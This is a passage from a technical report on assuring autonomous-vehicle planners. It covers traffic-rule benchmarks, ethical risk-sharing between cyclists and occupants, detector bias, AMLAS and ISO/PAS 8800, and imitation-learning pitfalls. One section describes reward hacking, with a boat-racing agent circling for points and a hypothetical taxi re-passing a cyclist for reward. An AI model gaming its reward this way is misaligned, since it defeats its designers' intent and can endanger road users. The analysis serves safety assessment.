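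The standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. However, five of the eight were versions of a simple hand-written model for following other cars, and none had explicit access to the traffic rules. The test therefore shows more about how poorly the usual scores detect disobeyed signs than about whether learned planners can obey them.

Smirnova and colleagues then gave one learned planner, PlanT-2, information about the signs and trained it further on drives that had passed the checkers. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, which shows that formal rules can be used to train a learned planner as well as test it. But the planner still failed in more than a quarter of cases, and the same checkers selected its training drives and scored its test. If a checker encodes a rule wrongly, the planner learns the error and the test counts it as correct. An assessor could guard against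 this by having a second team work from the text of the law to write some of the checkers independently.

The benchmark follows the Russian traffic code, and 91% of its signs have an equivalent in Germany. But it would not test the taxi's most important rule, the 1.5-metre rule, because that rule applies on every street in town and is not marked by any sign.

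## Deciding how risk may be shared among road users

Traffic law and a ranking of rules exclude many trajectories, but they often leave the planner several to choose from, and each exposes different people to danger. Suppose the taxi, which is 2 metres wide, reaches a stretch of road with 3.5-metre lanes and a broken centre line that it may cross. The cyclist's handlebar is again 1 metre from the kerb. Passing at the legal minimum of 1.5 metres leaves 2.5 metres of the oncoming lane free, while passing at 2 metres leaves 2 metres. If an oncoming car 1.8 metres wide then appears unexpectedly round a bend, it has 70 centimetres to spare beside the closer pass and 20 centimetres beside the wider one.

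The extra half metre protects a cyclist who wobbles, but it raises the risk of a head-on crash for the taxi's occupants and the oncoming driver. Almost every pass ends without a crash, but over millions of passes, the gap the planner aims for affects how many cyclists and how many car occupants get hurt.

A planner that minimised only its own vehicle's risk would tend to stay close to a cyclist, because hitting a bicycle does little harm to people in a car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user. In its tests, the risk to other road users generally differed from the risk to the automated vehicle, so a low risk to one does not imply a low risk to the other.

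### What two expert groups recommend

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, published 20 rules. The commission considers automated driving justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission calls a "positive balance of risks". Under its rules, vehicles should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If a crash is unavoidable, preventing injury to people takes priority over protecting animals and property, and the software may not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical condition. People who create mobility risks may not sacrifice those who are not involved in creating them.

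The commission rejects offsetting one life against another, but says that programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It reconciles these positions by considering the moment of programming, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, it serves everyone's interest, including that of the people it later fails to protect. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination. The commission could not agree on what a vehicle should do when it can save only some of several people already in imminent danger.

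In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The European Commission's 2022 regulation imposes similar requirements on the taxi. Where a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It may not prioritise its occupants' protection over that of people outside the vehicle, and its strategy for avoiding crashes should take vulnerability into account. These provisions prohibit some ways of weighing risks to different people but do not specify which one to use.

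*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), written by 14 experts advising the European Commission, goes further and recommends that no category of road user should be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Suppose human-driven taxis injure 60 car occupants and 40 cyclists over a certain distance, and automated taxis with a new planner injure 20 and 44 over the same distance. The planner fails the experts' test because cyclists are worse off, even though the fall in total injuries from 100 to 64 looks like a positive balance of risks. The experts apply this test to each new model or update, and do not accept less congestion or pollution as compensation for greater risk.

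Bonnefon and colleagues also want automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities. They divide each group's share of harm by its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours and 15% of the deaths, their ratio would be 3, and policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their vehicles will lower it. A vehicle may give cyclists more space even if this shifts some risk to less vulnerable road users, as long as the total harm to those users does not rise above its current level. The taxi's wider pass would meet this condition if the taxi's occupants and the drivers it meets remained at least as safe as they are today.

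This is hard to reconcile with the German commission's reasoning, since passing someone at a greater distance does not lower everyone's risk equally. The European group also suggests extra caution around young children, which means treating people differently by age. This conflicts less with the German ban on personal distinctions than it seems to, because the ban concerns unavoidable accidents, while giving a child extra room is a precaution in ordinary driving. A manufacturer can reduce the conflict further by making the vehicle respond to behaviour, such as wobbling, instead of estimated age.

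The European group treats dilemmas, in which the vehicle will inevitably harm someone, as an extreme case of everyday risk management, and does not specify whom the vehicle should harm. A vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the vehicle shared risk properly in the seconds before and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation.

### Two trajectories, three answers

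Researchers usually define risk as expected harm, the probability of a crash multiplied by the harm it would cause. In this example, trajectory A passes the cyclist at 1.5 metres and trajectory B at 2 metres. The values for expected harm to one occupant and to the cyclist are invented.

| | A: closer pass | B: wider pass | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the occupant | 1 | 5 | A |
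| Expected harm to the cyclist | 8 | 5 | B |
| Sum | 9 | 10 | A |
| Difference between the two | 7 | 0 | B |
| Harm to the worse-off person | 8 | 5 | B |

Minimising total risk selects A, because the wider pass in B lowers the cyclist's risk by 3 units but raises the occupant's by 4. Sharing the risk equally selects B, as does protecting whoever is worse off. All three principles use the same physics and estimates, so better sensors would not settle the disagreement.

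Equality cannot be the only principle, because a trajectory that gave both people 9 units would be perfectly equal, unlike A, but worse for both. The comparison also depends on who is included. If the oncoming driver faces 0 units in A and 5 in B, the sums become 9 and 15, which makes the case for A on total harm much stronger. The greatest individual harm is still 8 in A and 5 in B.

The table omits the option of waiting behind the cyclist. If waiting exposed the occupant to 0.5 units and the cyclist to 1, it would have the lowest sum and the lowest harm to the worse-off person, and its only drawback would be the delay. Strict equality would still favour B, although B is worse for both people. The planner has to choose between A and B only after somebody has decided that avoiding this delay is worth some risk.

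### A planner with the principles built in

The most complete attempt to put such principles into software comes from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, describe a planner that repeats four steps:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and calculates a risk for every road user on each of them.
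2. It sorts the candidates by validity, and rejects any that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk if a valid alternative exists.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available class.
4. It carries out the cheapest one for a single time step, then plans again.

The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. The network outputs a most likely path, surrounded by a bell-shaped distribution of other positions. The planner then calculates the chance that the vehicle's shape overlaps the other road user's at each moment.

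The harm estimate H runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For road user A colliding with road user B, this change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose the taxi weighs 1,800 kilograms and the cyclist with the bicycle 90. If the taxi hits the cyclist from behind at 50 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by a little over 9 metres per second and the taxi's by less than 0.5. The ratio is 20 to 1, the same as the ratio of their masses. In a head-on crash between two equally heavy cars at 50 km/h, each changes speed by 13.9 metres per second.

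The formula

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

converts the change in speed into harm. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients c to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The term c_area reflects where the impact occurs. H is the estimated probability of a serious injury, and it ignores age, gender and damage to property. For each road user, the planner takes the highest value of probability times harm along the trajectory. It does not add the values up, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

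The planner rejects trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, even if the vehicle then has to wait. In the researchers' example, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds this threshold, so the vehicle stays behind them. If every available trajectory is too risky, the planner considers only risk and ignores comfort and travel time. The researchers leave it to society to set the threshold.

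Among valid trajectories, the planner adds costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each w is a weight. J_B is the average risk of all detected road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M represents the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the importance of a person's risk if that person is responsible for it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of heavy vehicles always bear a little responsibility because of the danger they bring to the road.

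A has an average risk of 4.5 and a difference of 7, while B has 5 and 0. On these first two terms alone, B has the lower weighted total when 7w_E exceeds 0.5w_B, that is, when the weight on equality is more than one fourteenth of the weight on average risk. Adding the oncoming driver raises this threshold to three eighths.

The worst-case term, J_M, can favour the other trajectory. Suppose one unit in the table is a hundred-millionth on the harm scale. Suppose also that the only possible crash in A is with the cyclist, at a probability of 2 in 10 million and a harm of 0.4, which gives the cyclist's 8 units. In B, the occupant's 5 units come from a possible head-on crash, at a probability of 1 in 10 million and a harm of 0.5. The greatest possible harm is 0.4 in A and 0.5 in B, so J_M favours A. Two engineers could both claim to protect the worst-off and still choose different trajectories,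 because one looks at expected harm and the other at the worst outcome.

J_M is also on a different scale from the other terms. A harm of 0.5 is ten million times as large as an expected harm of 5 units, so the planner raises the harm to a power γ of at least 1. With γ = 25, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 3 units. The researchers gave every principle the same weight in their simulations, but equal weights do not by themselves give the principles equal influence.

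The responsibility term, J_R, also needs checking because, as printed in the preprint, it is a sum, while J_B is an average. With two road users, a person who is 60% responsible adds half of their risk through J_B and subtracts 60% of it through J_R, so together these terms would reward the planner for endangering that person. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would make the terms penalize this instead, as the researchers intend.

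### How the planner performed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on urban streets, rural roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. They took some scenarios from recordings and built others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimises only its own vehicle's risk, and a "standard" one that ignores risk.

Across the 100 highest risk values in each group, explicitly considering risk in planning lowered the risk for everyone. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the vehicle's occupants because a collision hurts them more.

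These risk values come from the same kind of model that the ethical planner uses to minimise risk, so a good score is partly built in. The crashes in the simulations are a more independent check, and they broadly confirmed the result, except that pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. The study shows that a planner can calculate and trade off risks for everyone in view, but it is weak evidence that cyclists would be hurt less often.

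### People whom the detector misses

The planner can share risk only among the people that the perception system detects. If the system misses the cyclist, the planner counts only the occupant's expected harm, which is 1 on trajectory A and 5 on the other. It then selects A, the worse choice for the cyclist, whether it minimises the sum of harms or protects the worst-off person. The equality principle has no effect because the planner has nobody to compare the occupant with, and its records contain no sign of unfairness.

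*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors performed differently for pedestrians with lighter and darker skin in an American driving dataset, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images and reported that they missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and children 19.67 points more often than adults. King's College London publicised both findings in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

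In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the retitled revision of their paper, Li and colleagues found again only the result for children. They report that the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The average skin-tone gap shrank to 0.44 points and was not statistically significant. Three detectors showed a significant difference, but they missed light-skinned people more often. The table gives the revised averages by time of day.

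| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The gap for children was significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset, which is strong evidence even though children made up only 591 of about 20,000 people labelled by age. The gap between men and women appears only at night. The evidence on skin tone is contradictory, although *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) lists higher miss rates for darker skin among the known biases. The detectors are research models that process single images, whereas a vehicle captures many successive images of a person and often has lidar and radar as well, so these figures don't measure the share of people a taxi would fail to detect.

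Size probably explains much of the gap for children, and this shows how a perception error can lead to a collision even when the planner treats everyone the same. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. If the detector only recognises people who appear at least that tall, the taxi detects the adult at 30 metres and the child at 20. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and emergency braking at 7 m/s², the taxi needs 20.7 metres to stop. It stops about 9 metres short of the adult but hits the child at about 11 km/h, although the planner responds in the same way to both. The planner could compensate by slowing the taxi wherever children are likely, before any are detected.

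Bonnefon and colleagues support special protection for a group only if there is evidence that the vehicle can detect its members reliably. This condition is awkward for children, who most need extra room but are also the group that detectors miss most.

### Are the harm estimates good enough?

The harm model is based on American crash data, and the planner's probabilities account for uncertainty about what other people will do but not for errors in perception or control. In 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving judged that no technology could yet reliably assess the consequences of a crash. The difference between a planner's risk estimates of 9 and 10 may therefore be noise.

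An engineer can test how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the true harm to the cyclist is c times the estimate in both trajectories. The sum is then 1 + 8c for A and 5 + 5c for B, so minimising the sum favours A only when c is below 1.33. Protecting the worse-off person favours B when c is above 0.625. If the plausible range for c is 0.8 to 1.5, the choice based on the sum is unreliable because it changes within that range, while protecting the worse-off person favours B throughout. When the plausible range includes a change in the decision, the taxi can wait.

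Uncertainty about harm remains even if the software does not estimate it. A fixed gap of 1.5 metres rests on an estimate of how dangerous a closer pass would be, and nobody can examine that estimate if nobody wrote it down. This is a reason to use explicit estimates to compare trajectories, but not to treat them as measurements.

### Who has the authority to set the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a social consensus and propose studying users' preferences next. They also suggest that countries, or even individuals, might choose different values. Individual choice is hard to defend, because a passenger who sets the weights decides how much danger a stranger on a bicycle must accept. The researchers also note that passengers have an incentive to prefer vehicles that protect them whatever the harm to others.

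Fernández Llorca and colleagues discuss "ethical goal functions", which would express society's priorities in a form that software can optimise. Legislators would enact them, and regulators could then check vehicles against them. This would give the weights democratic authority, but few legislators could work out the consequences of setting w_E to 0.1, and no procedure yet exists for collecting society's values and translating them into code.

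Legislators could more easily decide on outcomes. People can debate and vote on a rule such as "No group of road users may be worse off than today", and manufacturers could then choose any weights that satisfy it. Bonnefon and colleagues ask for public deliberation that includes all groups, which matters because cyclists may be a minority of voters. Until legislators make such decisions, the manufacturer's choice of weights has only the authority of a company decision, and an assessor should expect to see the reasons for it.

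### Weights that nobody wrote down

A learned planner has no line of code that sets w_E. If it imitates human drivers, it also imitates how they share risk. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than White pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

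Yoldas and colleagues tested whether language models make similar distinctions when they act as the driver. They used an image-reading model to turn street scenes into short descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross. They checked the descriptions by hand, kept 3,157, and varied only the pedestrian's personal characteristics. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of cases when the description gave no gender, but in 61% when the pedestrian was a woman and only 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most of its differences between groups were not significant.

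These models had no special training for driving, and a planner that receives only positions and speeds cannot react to a word such as "paralysed". But an end-to-end system that receives the whole camera image could react to a person's appearance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues doubt that a vehicle can deduce the right behaviour from training cases. Developers would need enough suitable cases, a way to derive the ethical principles behind them, and a way to justify the resulting decisions.

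If a planner's weights are implicit, that is a reason to measure them. Yoldas and colleagues show how to do this for personal characteristics, using pairs of scenarios that differ in only one detail. An assessor can use similar pairs to estimate how a planner trades one person's risk against another's. If the taxi repeatedly chooses A given the harms in the table, then any mixture of average risk and equality that describes its driving gives equality less than a fourteenth of the weight. Testing more pairs narrows the range of possible weights. If the taxi's choices contradict one another, no fixed weights describe the planner, and the manufacturer cannot claim that the planner shares risk according to a stated principle.

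## Specifying the data and the training

Developers shape how a learned planner drives by choosing the recorded driving it learns to imitate, the rewards used to train it and the trained version to keep. An assessor therefore has to examine how they specified and checked the data and the training.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process from the University of York that runs alongside the development of a learned component. In each stage, engineers produce documents and an argument that refers to them. Together, the arguments make up the component's part of the safety case. If a later stage reveals a problem, the engineers return to an earlier one.

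| Stage | What engineers produce | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the hazards of the whole vehicle | The hazard analysis missed something |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness | The measure does not reflect the danger |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | A situation is missing, or the labels are wrong |
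| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The model fits the quirks of its training data |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team, on data the developers have never seen | The verification data resemble the training data too closely |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and a log of the errors to expect from the model | An assumption made in development, such as daylight, no longer holds |

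The second stage translates a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians near the crossing" into properties that can be measured in the model's output. For a neural network that draws boxes on images, engineers might require boxes no more than 10% larger than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. This translation can lose much of the original requirement, because no measurement of a model gives its risk directly. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 and reading it as 70 each count as one error, but the second is far more dangerous.

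In the data stage, engineers write requirements for four properties of the data. Data are relevant if they match the conditions of use, complete if they cover the variation in those conditions, balanced if they contain enough of each kind of case, and accurate if the labels are right. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate a lack of balance with a model for detecting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. To illustrate accuracy, they cite a model for eye disease that made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled its labels by discussion instead of a majority vote.

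The verification team collects data intended to make the model fail, and hides them from the developers. Developers who saw these difficult cases could train the model to handle those particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 includes many of the same activities as AMLAS. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, engineers start a safety argument and define AI safety requirements, which corresponds to the first two stages of AMLAS. They then manage data, develop the model, and verify and validate it, as in stages three to six.

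ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety analysis of the AI system itself, in which engineers look for possible errors, trace their causes with established techniques such as fault trees, and change the data or design accordingly. It also defines a life cycle for the dataset, from requirements to maintenance, in which each safety requirement can be traced to the data that support it and the data back to the requirement. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the system and obtain new approval for a modified version. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the dataset life cycle to end-to-end driving and names completeness and independence as properties that datasets need.

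Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, emphasise returning to the vehicle's requirements when the AI cannot meet its own. Engineers may not find suitable data, for example, or the model may not cope with new conditions. The engineers can then narrow the ODD, use another type of sensor or add a redundant system. If the planner never learns to pass cyclists safely beside parked vans, the taxi's manufacturer can keep the service out of streets where vans park.

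Abbaspour and colleagues derive example requirements, meant only as a proof of concept, for software that checks whether a vehicle is inside its ODD. At least 99% of the software's classifications must be correct, it may make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and it must compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, the software makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours at the minimum rate, so 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors, while the hourly limit permits one. The example shows why a percentage requirement should specify what is being counted.

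The life cycle also may not cover every weakness. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) concludes that existing standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

### SMIRK, a complete example for perception

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, the emergency brake on which an earlier team had tried ALTAI. They kept the ODD as simple as possible: a simulated country road in clear daylight, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The safety case still needed 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

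The team wrote 20 data requirements. To meet those on completeness, for instance, the images had to show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. A simulator then generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones, for which SMIRK should not brake. The team divided eight human figures between the datasets so that the network never trained on a figure that appeared in the tests.

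The network alone raised too many false alarms and needed SMIRK's safety cage, in which a second network rejects unfamiliar objects. The table shows the results on the independent verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With rejection of unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
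| False detections per image, up to 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version of SMIRK meets all its written requirements. The network alone raises too many false alarms, and the combination misses pedestrians in more than the 1% of sequences that the requirement allows. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this holds only for the limits they tested.

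The averages also hide which pedestrians SMIRK missed because of the second network. That network caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them (92%) came from images of the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. He probably looked unfamiliar because none of the three figures in the training data was a worker. A mechanism meant to make SMIRK safer therefore made it worse at recognising people who work on roads, and no requirement was specific enough to reveal this.

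The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked every time, including in the four scenarios with the worker, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, braking had cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian who started 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second and was hit at 15.99. The car had about a second before impact, and full braking for most of that time should have cut its speed by several metres per second, so an assessor would want to know when the brakes took effect. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to avoid it.

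### From images to trajectories

The simulator that generates SMIRK's images also records where the pedestrian is, so every image has a correct answer. A planner's data have no single correct answer, because several trajectories past a cyclist may be acceptable, and the one the driver chose may not be among them.

Treating the driver's choice as the correct answer can even produce a trajectory that no driver would choose. Suppose half the recorded drivers stay behind the cyclist, with the right side of the car 0.5 metres from the kerb, and the other half pull out to 2.5 metres and pass. A planner that minimises its average squared error will aim for 1.5 metres. If the cyclist's handlebar is 1 metre from the kerb and the taxi keeps moving, the taxi will pass half a metre from the handlebar.

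Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for learning from labelled examples, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not list reinforcement learning among the methods its dataset life cycle covers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS to planners that learn from rewards. These planners generate their own experience, so the data stage produces three plans instead of three datasets: one for training, one for the developers' tests and one for independent verification. The four data properties then apply to the simulator. Accuracy, for example, means that simulated vehicles move like real ones. Requirements apply to whole sequences of actions, because a single action, such as steering left, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

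The paper's example is a small simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a target in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and never spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Reached the target | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
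| Verification, 250 starts near an obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The developers accepted the vehicle on thin evidence from their own test. With 1,000 trials, chance can move the success rate by about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could be below 60% despite the measured 60.2%. Some missions could also have taken 20 steps or more, even though the average was 15.9. The verification team found the problem by starting the vehicle 20 to 30 centimetres from an obstacle, where it missed two of its three requirements. The equivalent for the taxi is to start simulations in awkward positions, such as alongside a cyclist who is about to swerve, and to keep those positions secret from the developers.

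### Data requirements for overtaking a cyclist

The next table applies the four properties to a planner that learns to overtake from recorded drivers. The numbers are illustrative.

| Property | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The recordings come from town streets with one lane in each direction, and positions contain the errors of the taxi's own perception, up to 0.2 m | A planner trained on perfect positions never learns to allow for errors |
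| Completeness: road width | Four bands of lane width between 2.75 and 3.75 m | Width decides whether a lawful pass is possible |
| Completeness: cyclists | Children, younger adults, older adults, cargo bikes and handcycles, each riding steadily, wobbling and swerving round an obstacle | They need different amounts of room |
| Completeness: oncoming traffic | Five bands of distance, from under 100 m to no car in sight, with most cases between 120 and 200 m | The right decision changes at about 160 m |
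| Completeness: near misses | At least 500 passes that began to go wrong, each with a safe way out | Smooth drives contain no examples of recovery |
| Balance | At least 50 encounters for each combination of width, cyclist, riding style and oncoming distance | Rare cyclists otherwise have little influence on training |
| Accuracy | Independent equipment measures each gap to within 0.1 m | Engineers need the true gap to decide which passes are lawful |
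| Accuracy: lawful examples | The planner copies no pass with a measured gap under 1.6 m or any other breach of section 5 | A measured 1.6 m may be 1.5 m in reality |

The planner itself does not need to know a cyclist's age. Engineers use the age only to check the coverage of the data.

Meeting the balance requirement takes a lot of data. Four widths, five kinds of cyclist, three riding styles and five distances make 300 combinations, or 15,000 encounters at 50 per combination. Handcycles account for 60 of the combinations, or 3,000 encounters. If one cyclist in a thousand rides a handcycle, the manufacturer would have to record about three million encounters to collect these, even if they were spread evenly over the combinations. The manufacturer will therefore need staged or simulated encounters, and will have to show that they resemble real ones closely enough.

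On narrow streets, where a lawful pass is often impossible, most of the recorded passes may be unlawful. If engineers delete these recordings, the training data will contain few examples of narrow streets, and the planner will have to extrapolate there. It's better to keep the situation and replace the driver's action with a lawful one, usually waiting. Similarly, the planner should copy the recovery from a near miss but not the misjudgement that made it necessary. Engineers have to decide where the misjudgement ends and the recovery begins, and they should record that decision in the log of how they produced the data.

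The verification data should come from streets, days and cyclists that do not appear in the training data. Two recordings of the same street on the same morning are nearly identical, so a planner trained on one will do well on the other.

### Two ways in which copying fails

Even with good recordings, a planner that imitates drivers has no example to follow once a mistake takes it into a situation the drivers avoided. A planner that decides ten times a second makes 56 decisions during the more cautious of the overtaking manoeuvres calculated earlier, which takes 5.6 seconds. If it makes a mistake in one decision out of a thousand and recovers immediately each time, it makes 0.06 bad decisions per manoeuvre on average. If each mistake makes all the remaining decisions bad too, the average is about 1.6, nearly thirty times as many.

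*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) demonstrates this compounding of errors in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. A program that learned to steer from a human player's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were all so similar. The researchers then let the program steer, collected the situations it got into, added the correct steering for each one and trained it again. After 15 rounds it no longer fell off. The near misses in the table serve the same purpose for the taxi.

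A planner can also learn to treat a consequence of a driver's decision as its cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program trained on images that include the light may learn to brake when the light is on, and then fail to brake for a pedestrian. In their tests on several video games, programs trained with the player's previous action displayed on the screen played worse than programs trained without it.

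For the taxi, the misleading clue could be its own speed. Suppose recorded drivers follow a cyclist for 20 seconds before pulling out. At ten decisions a second, a planner that always repeats its last action would match 199 of the 200 decisions (99.5%) and would never overtake. Engineers can look for this failure by changing only the taxi's recent speed in a recorded situation and checking whether the planner's decision changes when it shouldn't.

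### Rewards that say the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning avoids both problems to some extent, because the planner learns from the results of its own actions, but what it learns depends on the reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. A taxi rewarded for each overtaking manoeuvre could similarly drop back and pass the same cyclist again.

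These experiments with imitation and rewards all use games. They prove that the failures exist but do not show how often they occur in a modern planner.

A reward can also be wrong without having a loophole. Suppose the taxi loses one point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for hitting a cyclist, and that waiting would delay it by 20 seconds. The planner then passes whenever the chance of a collision is below 2%. With a penalty of a million points, it passes whenever the chance is below 1 in 50,000. If 100 taxis each made 50 passes a day at that risk, they would hit a cyclist every ten days on average. With a still higher penalty, the taxi would rarely pass at all. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes an alternative in which engineers measure violations separately from the reward and set a limit on them. They then have to justify the limit, which is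 easier to discuss than a number of points.

The same paper contains a sign error and a labelling error. In its printed formula, the vehicle's reward is its progress minus a cost, but the cost of a collision is −10, so a crash would earn ten points. The formal requirements also swap two outcome codes. The paper assigns code 2 to a collision and code 3 to reaching the target, but then requires code 2 in at least 60% of missions and code 3 in at most 10%. The reported results make sense only if the team's software used the correct sign and codes. An assessor should therefore read the reward in the software that ran, as well as its description.

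### Planners built on language models

Some recent planners are built on models already trained on broad, general data. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) of Waymo built *EMMA* on Google's Gemini. It takes camera images and written navigation instructions, and outputs the trajectory as text. At that time it could process only a few images at once and did not use lidar or radar. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a short explanation before the trajectory, and does both in 99 milliseconds in a vehicle.

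A general-purpose model may recognise a situation that is missing from the driving data, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder. But AMLAS is difficult to apply to it, because the data stage has largely happened elsewhere. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that a car maker who buys such a model controls neither its training data nor its training. The car maker can write requirements for the data but cannot enforce them.

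ISO/PAS 8800 addresses "value alignment", which means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Feakins and colleagues find the guidance brief and incomplete for language models. Its five suggested methods are adversarial testing, robustness testing, ethical frameworks, value specification and reward modelling. For a model bought from another company, value specification consists largely of written instructions to the model, which remain unproven in safety-critical use. Reward modelling requires further training, which takes considerable resources and is usually done by the model's developer. Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety argument from these methods but could not complete it, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor for such a model would work.

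They also tested four models, with 30 requests each, in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that uses a language model to turn a spoken request into a vehicle command. The distances in the table are how far the taxi would travel at 50 km/h during the delay.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
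| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Not given for the whole chain (17.5 s for the model alone) | 105 s | 1.5 km |

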